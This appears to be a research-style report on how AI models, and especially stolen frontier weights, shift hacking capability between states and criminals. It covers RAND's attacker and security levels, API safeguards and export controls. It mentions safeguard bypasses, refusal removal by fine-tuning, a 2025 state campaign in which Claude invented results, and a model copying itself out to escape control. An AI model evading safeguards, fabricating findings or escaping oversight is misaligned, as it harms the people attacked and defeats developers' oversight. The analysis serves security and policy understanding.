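# How AI changes the gap between state and non-state hackers, and what stolen model weights add

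## State and non-state hackers, and how each can reach an AI model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them, which helps defenders patch their systems and intruders break in. How much intruders gain depends on which models they can get and what limits apply to their use. A government with a strong intelligence service might copy the best model from the company that built it and run it without limits. Criminals are more likely to rent time on a commercial model, whose owner can watch what they do, or to download a free one that is somewhat less capable.

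### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text, until the model's output is good. After training, the model answers a question by doing arithmetic on the question and the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), put the size of the leading models' files at the time in the terabytes.

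Nearly all of a model's cost comes before its weights exist. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit) and computing power to run the model. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The hardware can be modest. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips are enough to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

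A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether it is on sale or kept for the developer's own staff.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Customers use it without receiving the weights, through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the provider's computers and get answers back. Because every request passes through those computers, the provider can add safeguards such as filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, checking identities and banning customers who break the rules. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests.

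An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, but most come without the training code or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some, such as Meta's Llama models, carry restrictive licences. Releasing weights lets researchers study the model, lets companies run it without sending their data to anyone, and lets people who could never afford to train a model build on an existing one.

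The same openness removes most of the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model. The developer gives up that control on the day of release. Refusal training remains in the weights, but a user who has them can often undo it by training the model a little further, known as fine-tuning. The developer also cannot take the model back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

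Closed and open models differ less sharply than the names suggest. OpenAI, for example, lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API, so they can change how the model behaves without having its weights. For an attacker, though, the main difference is whether they have a copy of the weights.

### Five levels of attacker

AI companies tend to be vague about which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies of twelve frontier developers and finds labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", often undefined. RAND's scale of operational capacity (OC) is more exact, because it sorts hacking operations by people, time, money and infrastructure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full definitions. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled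 Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research non-profit GovAI, adds a rough count of how many actors worldwide can reach each level but no higher.

| Level | RAND's title | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical actors | Rough number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 million |
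| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
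| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | 5 |

Budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The top two levels also differ from the rest in more than money. A state operation has legal cover at home, can intercept communications infrastructure, and may draw on access its agencies built up over decades. RAND adds that a state reuses its tools, so one more attack costs it far less than developing the capability from nothing.

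The scale rates operations, and an actor who can mount a large one can also mount a small one. China can run an OC5 operation, but most of its hackers' operations will rank lower. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee who has little money and perhaps no hacking skill but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment.

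The last column implies that between 15 and 55 actors, nearly all of them states, rank above more than a million individuals and groups. These numbers deserve little weight beyond their order of magnitude. They come from a small survey, with 21 respondents in its first wave and 17 in its second, and Halstead and Righetti chose the cybersecurity experts among them partly because they were easy to reach. The count also treats each state as a single actor, and a count of teams would look quite different. For example, China is one of the five actors at the top, although Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, implied that it has more than 175,000 hackers.

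### Where the line between state and non-state falls

By the usual definitions, a state-affiliated actor is a hacking group that is part of a government, works for one or takes direction from one. A non-state actor is a criminal, activist, terrorist or lone hacker whom no government directs. Many hackers fit both descriptions or move between them.

Contractors are the most common case. In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers, employees of an ostensibly private company called i-Soon, and members of a hacking group that researchers call APT27. According to a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), i-Soon sold stolen data to China's security services, as well as platforms they could use for their own hacking. The company's victims included Chinese dissidents, an American news organisation and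 several Asian governments. US officials told reporters that i-Soon charged the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into (Fortune, 2025). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations a smear.

A company that lives on such fees cannot be spending millions on each break-in, though the fees don't show exactly what it spends. By budget alone, its work falls between the ceilings of OC2 and OC3. The customer was a major power, but a criminal gang could have mounted operations of the same size.

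Two of the accused, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, are harder to classify as state or non-state hackers. Prosecutors describe them as prolific members of APT27 who started hacking for profit as early as 2013, The Record reports, and the FBI says they maintained ties to i-Soon and the Chinese government. The Justice Department describes the accused collectively as freelancers or i-Soon employees who broke into computers at the direction of Chinese ministries. Such people are state-affiliated only when they work on a ministry's commission, but they use the same skills, and very likely the same tools, when they steal for themselves.

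This arrangement is still in use. In August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they said a firm in Nanjing had run for clients that included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. One platform, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected thousands of them. The other, QTRouter, passed attack traffic through those devices so that it seemed to come from ordinary users near the target. According to an FBI affidavit, the ministry paid the firm (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*). The Chinese embassy replied that its government opposes all forms of cyberattack. The China analyst Dakota Cary says in The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* that the number of companies offering such niche services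 "has exploded" over the past decade.

A government that stole an AI model would have to decide whether to let its contractors use it. If it kept the weights inside one agency, much of what we call state hacking would go on without them, but sharing them with contractors would mean trusting people who sometimes steal for themselves.

Criminal gangs that their government tolerates are closer to the non-state end. Western governments have long accused Russia of sheltering ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, as long as the gangs leave Russian targets alone. This shelter lowers a gang's risk of arrest but does not supply orders, staff or equipment, so the gang remains a non-state actor at around OC3. That would change if a security service began to assign it targets or give it tools.

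North Korea's hackers work for the state, and Halstead and Righetti place the country at OC4, but much of their work is robbery. The FBI held North Korea responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. RAND repeats an allegation that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, 10% to 20% of its military budget. If both figures are about right, one theft brought in more than the whole programme costs in a year. Knowing that a state directs an operation is not enough to establish its size or its purpose, which may be theft rather than spying.

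### Five routes to a model

The simplest way to reach a capable model is to open an API account. Attackers can use their own names and hope to go unnoticed, or sign up with false details and someone else's payment card. Either way, the model's safeguards still apply, and the attackers may lose the account. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) observes that OpenAI will probably ban a hacker it catches using ChatGPT. Attackers are also limited to the models a company chooses to sell. Anthropic initially kept Mythos from the general public because of the model's hacking ability, a decision Zhang cites as an example of a developer holding back a dangerous model.

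Attackers can also use someone else's account. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to the provider, and anyone who has it can send requests at that customer's expense. Criminals trade in stolen keys and in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A stolen key hides the attacker's identity better than a false name does, but the requests still run on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor them.

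An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can use it without going through the model's provider. The download is free, but the attacker needs hardware, owned or rented, and enough skill to set up the model and remove its refusals. Saxe expects some criminals to start doing this for others, hosting open-weight models and selling access on a black market, much as they already sell malicious software.

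Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It copies some of the stronger model's ability but not its weights. The result's quality depends on how many answers the copier can collect and how good a model they start from.

The last route is weight theft, which means copying a closed model's weights without permission by hacking into the developer, recruiting an insider or getting physical access to the machines. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the defences that would stop an operation at the matching OC level. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments may find it easier to get weights from companies on their own soil. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect where the local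 intelligence service is willing to use state power against the developer.

States can use the same cheaper routes as criminals, since an intelligence officer can open an account or download a file like anybody else. If states have an advantage in access, it comes from having one more option than criminals, and its size depends on how much better that option is than the others.

### The argument in four premises

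The case for expecting AI to favour states, and for expecting states to do the most harm with it, rests on four premises.

1. Some states can steal the weights of frontier models.
2. Most criminals cannot, and depend on APIs or open-weight models.
3. Stolen weights are worth much more to an attacker than those substitutes.
4. Whoever has the greatest capability causes the most damage.

If the first three hold, theft widens the gap between the most capable states and everyone else. Predicting harm from that gap also requires the fourth.

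The first premise depends on which of the five levels of operation could get through AI companies' current defences. The second depends on criminals lacking the skill to steal model weights and on states keeping stolen weights to themselves, because a copy that leaked or was sold would reach criminals who could never have carried out the theft.

The third premise compares the stolen model with the models an attacker could otherwise use, so it can become true or false even if the stolen file stays the same. The stolen model's advantage shrinks whenever a better open-weight model appears, and it grows if providers tighten their safeguards or keep their strongest models off the market. The advantage also depends on the task. A frontier model may be no more useful than a free one for writing a convincing phishing email, but it may be much more useful for finding an unknown flaw in widely used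 software.

The fourth premise concerns motives as much as ability. Halstead and Righetti, who model attacks by self-spreading malicious software, multiply an actor's capability by its willingness to attack and by the damage an attack would do. By this calculation, a state with excellent tools but no wish to use them destructively adds little to the expected harm, and a large population of moderately capable criminals could add more. So even if the first three premises are true and states pull well ahead in hacking, other actors could still cause most of the damage.

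Restricting open-weight releases would affect both the second and third premises. Criminals would lose one of the two substitutes they rely on, which would make stolen weights relatively more valuable to any state that had them.

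## What holding the weights gives an attacker that an API does not

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone who pays for an account, but offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has stricter safeguards, the most important of which are separate programs that run alongside the model on the provider's systems. A thief who copied Fable's weights would not get those programs, and so would have roughly the equivalent of Mythos. The stolen weights would still include the model's trained refusals, but fine-tuning can often remove them.

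### What the provider can see and stop

When a hacker sends a request to an API, the model may refuse it. If it doesn't, a classifier may still block the exchange. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Fable 5 on 80 of its own programming tasks, including some security work. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, 14 of them ended in a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

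Attackers do get past such barriers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, a lone operator went from Claude's refusal to a live attack in 40 minutes, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. But a provider that finds a bypass on its API can block it, while no developer can send that fix to a stolen copy. When Amazon researchers reported a bypass for Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

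Monitoring continues after a request has gone through. Anthropic keeps the traffic of its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some business customers have exemptions. It introduced this rule in June 2026, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. If it finds one, it can close the account.

A criminal can often replace a lost account, but a state has more to lose because the provider's records may show its targets, its methods and the software flaws it knows about. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that there is now "potential government visibility" alongside safety monitoring. For a Chinese or Russian intelligence service, using Fable in an operation means describing that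 operation to an American company in regular contact with American officials. If the service ran the weights on its own machines, it would tell nobody. Rented machines are less private because the cloud company knows who pays for them, even if it does not read what the model writes.

Holding the weights also allows deeper retraining. Customers can fine-tune some closed models through an API, but they have to give the provider their training data and work within its limits. An intelligence agency with its own store of unpublished flaws and attack tools could train a stolen model on them in secret.

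API users can also use only the models that are on sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, in April 2026, but sold no model of that class to the public until Fable 5 in June. Someone who stole the weights in April would have had a Mythos-class model two months before ordinary customers. Their lead in hacking ability would have lasted longer, because Fable's safeguards still keep customers from using the model's full hacking ability.

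Attackers get most of these freedoms from open-weight models too, which anyone can download. An attacker who mainly wants privacy and no refusals therefore doesn't need to steal anything. Stealing a model is worth the trouble only if it is much better at the task than the best open-weight one.

### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. On 9 June the company released Mythos 5 to these partners and Fable 5 to everyone. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said its classifiers, which also cover biology, chemistry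 and distillation, together affected fewer than 5% of sessions. A hacker would have had a far higher proportion of sessions affected, and would have received much of the help from Opus 4.8.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The order came after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass. The researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

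The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, though officials could reasonably fear that there were other bypasses.

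The order also stretched the law by treating remote use of a model as an export, an interpretation that the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

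On 26 June the government exempted a group of trusted American organisations from the controls on Mythos 5 only, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the decision covered only those two models, so the government could act in the same way against a later one. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That limit has also ended, and a version called GPT-5.6 Sol is now among OpenAI's ordinary models. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the models throughout these restrictions.

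In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that eased safeguards for people who verified their identity. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work, for the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. The programme's successor, Daybreak, has an easier tier called Blue and a stricter one called Red.

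The table shows how things stood in early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its companion page on Mythos, and OpenAI's help pages.

| Model | Who can use it | Help with hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying customers | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, unless Anthropic has approved the customer for lighter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations vetted by Anthropic | Lighter safeguards for approved security work |
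| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI customers, depending on their plan | Standard safeguards, with fewer refusals for organisations in Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Fewer refusals |

Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and its members may not resell or pass on access. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered, so a stolen API key would not be enough. A thief would probably have to work from inside an approved organisation's network. That is harder than buying a key on a criminal forum, but much easier than stealing the weights from OpenAI. A good intelligence service might prefer this route, if it could accept that OpenAI would still be monitoring its requests.

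### What a stolen copy lacks

A stolen model does not get its developer's later improvements. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and its successor, Mythos 5.2, scored 76.3%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. The three models ranked in the same order on a second cybersecurity test. A thief who had stolen Mythos 5.1 would therefore now have a weaker model for these tasks than Opus 5.5, although the public can use Opus 5.5 only with safeguards on.

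The thief could not easily build the next version either. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also taken many of the company's research secrets. A thief without those secrets would have to break in again, and by then the developer might have tightened its security.

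A model also needs software to hack anything, because by itself it only produces text. Another program has to run its commands on a computer, return the results and keep it working towards a goal. The model and this program together are called an agent. Developers tune this software to their own models, and Moonshot recommends its own program for Kimi K3. Yet when Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in Anthropic's program, the model's score on one set of programming tasks rose slightly, from 72.9 to 73.7. Hacking may be more demanding than programming, but the software looks fairly easy to replace.

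Stolen weights would be most useful to people who are already competent hackers, because someone still has to check the model's work. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The group had built its own software to direct Claude, mostly from freely available tools, and left an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work to the model. But Claude exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). According to CSIS, less skilled criminals often cannot tell when the model has made a mistake.

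### Running one copy, and running a thousand

Attackers who hold the weights must also supply the computing power, which an API provider would otherwise supply. No frontier developer publishes its model's size, so this example uses Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them can just hold the weights, with almost none left for the working memory the model needs to run.

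In practice it takes more. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron, partly because the format stores scaling factors beside the 4-bit numbers. Holding it takes twelve H200s. These usually come eight to a server, so an attacker would probably use two servers, which would leave about 700 gigabytes free for working memory. With newer chips, one server is enough. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for a popular program that runs models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s, and AMD says eight of its MI355X chips are enough. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips suits a company with many customers.

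A stolen model could be larger or smaller than this, and it might be stored less compactly. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits. A model of the same size stored at 16 bits would need forty H200s, unless the thief compressed it and accepted some loss of quality.

If an H200 rents for $3 an hour (an illustrative price), one copy on sixteen chips costs about $1,150 a day. The table shows how long a budget at each of RAND's ceilings would last if an operation spent it all on computing.

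| Copies running | H200 chips | Cost per day | Criminal syndicate, $1 million (OC3) | Capable state, $10 million (OC4) | Top state's priority, $1 billion (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $1,150 | 2.4 years | 24 years | No practical limit |
| 100 | 1,600 | $115,000 | 9 days | 12 weeks | 24 years |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | $1.15 million | 21 hours | 9 days | 2.4 years |

A well-funded gang could keep one copy of the model running for as long as it liked. Running a thousand copies would use up its whole budget in less than a day and would strain most states too. Running them for a year would cost about $420 million, roughly the lower estimate of what North Korea spends on all its cyber operations.

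One copy can serve many agents at once, though. If twenty agents shared each copy, a thousand agents would need only fifty copies, which would cost about $58,000 a day. A syndicate with a million dollars could pay for 17 days of this, but not a full year, if it could rent 800 chips without anyone asking questions.

An attacker can buy capacity through an API without owning any chips, but the provider sees the traffic, and heavy use is more likely to attract attention. Running the weights on a private server avoids this scrutiny, but the server's capacity limits how many agents the attacker can run. To run a very large number of agents in secret for months, an attacker needs both the weights and a great many chips, and almost no one except a major state could have both. Much of a state's advantage would therefore come from its data centres.

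American export policy affects how many chips some of these states can get. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But the bureau now considers exports of H200s to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). China might therefore run a stolen American model on legally bought American chips.

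### Why steal weights at all

Banerjee's list of reasons for stealing weights begins with two he thinks are weak. One is to sell access to the stolen model through a public API. A country such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief who stole an unreleased model might have something special to sell, but the developer could then release its own best model at a lower price. The other reason is to learn how the developer does its research, but the weights reveal little about that.

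Banerjee takes other motives more seriously. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. A thief might also use an unreleased model to speed up AI research. For example, if OpenAI had a model that made its researchers five times as productive, a country that was behind could steal it and catch up much faster. The model might even copy itself out to escape its developer's control. Banerjee also mentions activists who might steal a model to publish it on principle, but he thinks this is very unlikely.

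The thief could also sell the weights to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much, because open-weight models may be only a few months behind and the buyer would have the same trouble making money from an API or learning from the file. Selling access publicly would also be risky, because a developer can train its model to react to a secret phrase and then use that phrase to test whether a suspicious service is running a copy.

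These doubts are persuasive about the ordinary market but less so about the criminal one. A seller of unrestricted hacking help would not have to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on price, because neither company sells such help to the public. Some criminals already pay for inferior versions. CSIS mentions Xanthorox AI, a subscription service starting at $300 that writes malicious code, often with serious errors. In this market, a stolen model would compete mainly with open-weight models whose refusals had been removed, so its price would again depend on how good those models were.

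A state would have less reason to enter such a market. The income would be small compared with a major power's budget, and every customer would increase the chance of the theft being discovered. A country such as North Korea, which needs the money, might enter anyway.

### Whether states or criminals gain more

A better model might add little to what the states most able to steal weights can already do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and these states' intelligence services employ some of those experts.

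The security company CrowdStrike similarly judges that moderately resourced attackers are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI, according to CSIS. These attackers know enough to check and use a model's output, but until now they have lacked the staff to work quickly and at scale. Russia and China, by contrast, have mostly used AI to refine things they could already do. When the Russian state group APT28 built a language model into its malware, CrowdStrike found no meaningful improvement in how well it worked.

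CrowdStrike's examples of its middle tier are Akira, a criminal gang that has attacked more than 250 organisations, and North Korea. AI could therefore narrow the gap between North Korea and Russia as well as the gap between gangs and governments. The judgement seems to rest largely on attacks from 2025 and earlier, when hackers used models that were on general sale or free to download. It is good evidence about those models, but weaker evidence of what a major power would do with a stolen one and thousands of chips.

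States are also short of skilled people, which is one reason even the leading powers reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that work that once needed teams of experienced operators can now run continuously and in parallel. The Chinese campaign of 2025 fits this argument. The group presumably had capable hackers, but it still handed most of the work to an American company's model, at the risk of being caught.

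If a model really does 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The true gain would be smaller, because people have to check the results, and the attackers broke into only a few of that campaign's thirty or so targets. But a state can benefit from running more operations however good its hackers already are.

CrowdStrike could be right about proportions even if the largest states gained more in total. For example, a state might run 100 operations a year and a gang 10. If AI doubled the state's output and quadrupled the gang's, the state would go from running ten times as many operations as the gang to five times as many, but it would add 100 operations while the gang added 30. How much a state gained from stolen weights would then depend on how many worthwhile targets it currently leaves alone for lack of staff.

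## How hard it is to steal a frontier model, or to copy one through its answers

The usual standard for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights ("attack vectors") from these interviews and published cases. It included a method if it found evidence that the method had succeeded in a real attack, or if enough of the experts vouched for it.

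| Category | Methods | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to take control of a computer |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains a password or another means of logging in |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that decides who may log in |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
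| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits the software that builds and runs the model, or the model's own answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Taps communications or picks up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaches the machines in person, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier of software, equipment or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee |

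The categories are largely separate ways in, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, fixing every flaw in its software does not protect a company from a bribed engineer.

### What the probabilities mean

The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker, based on how likely a single operation using it was to succeed. For example, according to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software behind a model, while a top state would have more than 80%.

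RAND told the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic defences, and to count a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so these figures are not the odds of stealing a model. A real theft would usually take several methods in a row. If it took three, each with an independent 80% chance, it would succeed about half the time, and at 20% each, less than 1% of the time. But attackers can try again, and ten independent attempts at a step with a 20% chance give an 89% chance that at least one works.

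Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for everyone up to the level of a criminal syndicate (OC3) but feasible for states at OC4 or OC5. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but much less about states. Some thought SL3 defences would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The experts were therefore most divided on the first premise, that some states can steal frontier weights.

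RAND suspects that its scores are too low for the strongest attackers, because analysts can score only the methods they know about. It cites a case where attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a computer security company. The scores also reflect conditions in 2024, and a small team with a strong AI model may now be able to do what used to take a larger team.

### The five security levels

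Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to a level of attacker, and a company has to meet all the requirements of the lower security levels to reach a higher one.

| Level | Should stop | Main idea | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial products and cloud services | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Good practice everywhere, with weights kept only on servers | Not specified |
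| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people can reach the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by capable states | The most important protections built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers | 8 |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of the equipment needed did not exist, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

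### How Anthropic and OpenAI rated in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

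Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by the Greek news site Protothema. Anthropic said defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment and that government and industry had to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission is better evidence than an anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

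If the ratings are right, others besides China, Russia and the United States could steal the weights. SL3 defences are not meant to stop an OC4 operation, and GovAI's researchers put North Korea and Iran at OC4. A company slightly below SL3 might also lose its weights to an insider or an exceptionally good criminal gang. That weakens the second premise a little, but most criminals are at OC1 or OC2 and would still fail.

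A single number describes a company's security only crudely, though. The levels are cumulative, so a company that lacks one SL3 measure stays below SL3 even if it has adopted some harder ones. RAND also says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules, so two assessors could reasonably rate the same company differently.

Both companies have been tightening their defences. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI began keeping internal systems offline in 2025 unless someone approves a connection, and it now lets employees into only the projects they are cleared for. Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, four days before the Financial Times article. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better.

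Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Those models may therefore be better protected than a company-wide rating suggests. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay of the next model. He also promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

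Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He called that number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Fixing them made the company safer, but until recently an attacker could have found them.

### Why the lack of reported thefts tells us little

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. The Israeli news site ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken a model from either company. The nearest cases are leaks. RAND counts one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so these leaks are little evidence of whether an intruder can get into a well-guarded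 data centre.

If someone had stolen a frontier model, the public probably wouldn't know. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. The thief wants to keep the theft secret, and a company that finds out may prefer not to announce it. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Similarly, the Washington Post did not report until 2013 that American spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

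The lack of any public report is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. As a rough calculation, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen one, and that any such theft would have a 10% chance of being public by now. The lack of a report should lower their estimate to about 47%.

### Why the size of the file helps the defender

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out of the data centre. Weights are very large files, so they take longer to send out than emails or source code, which can leave in moments. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* therefore suggests limiting the total amount of data that can leave the servers that run a model.

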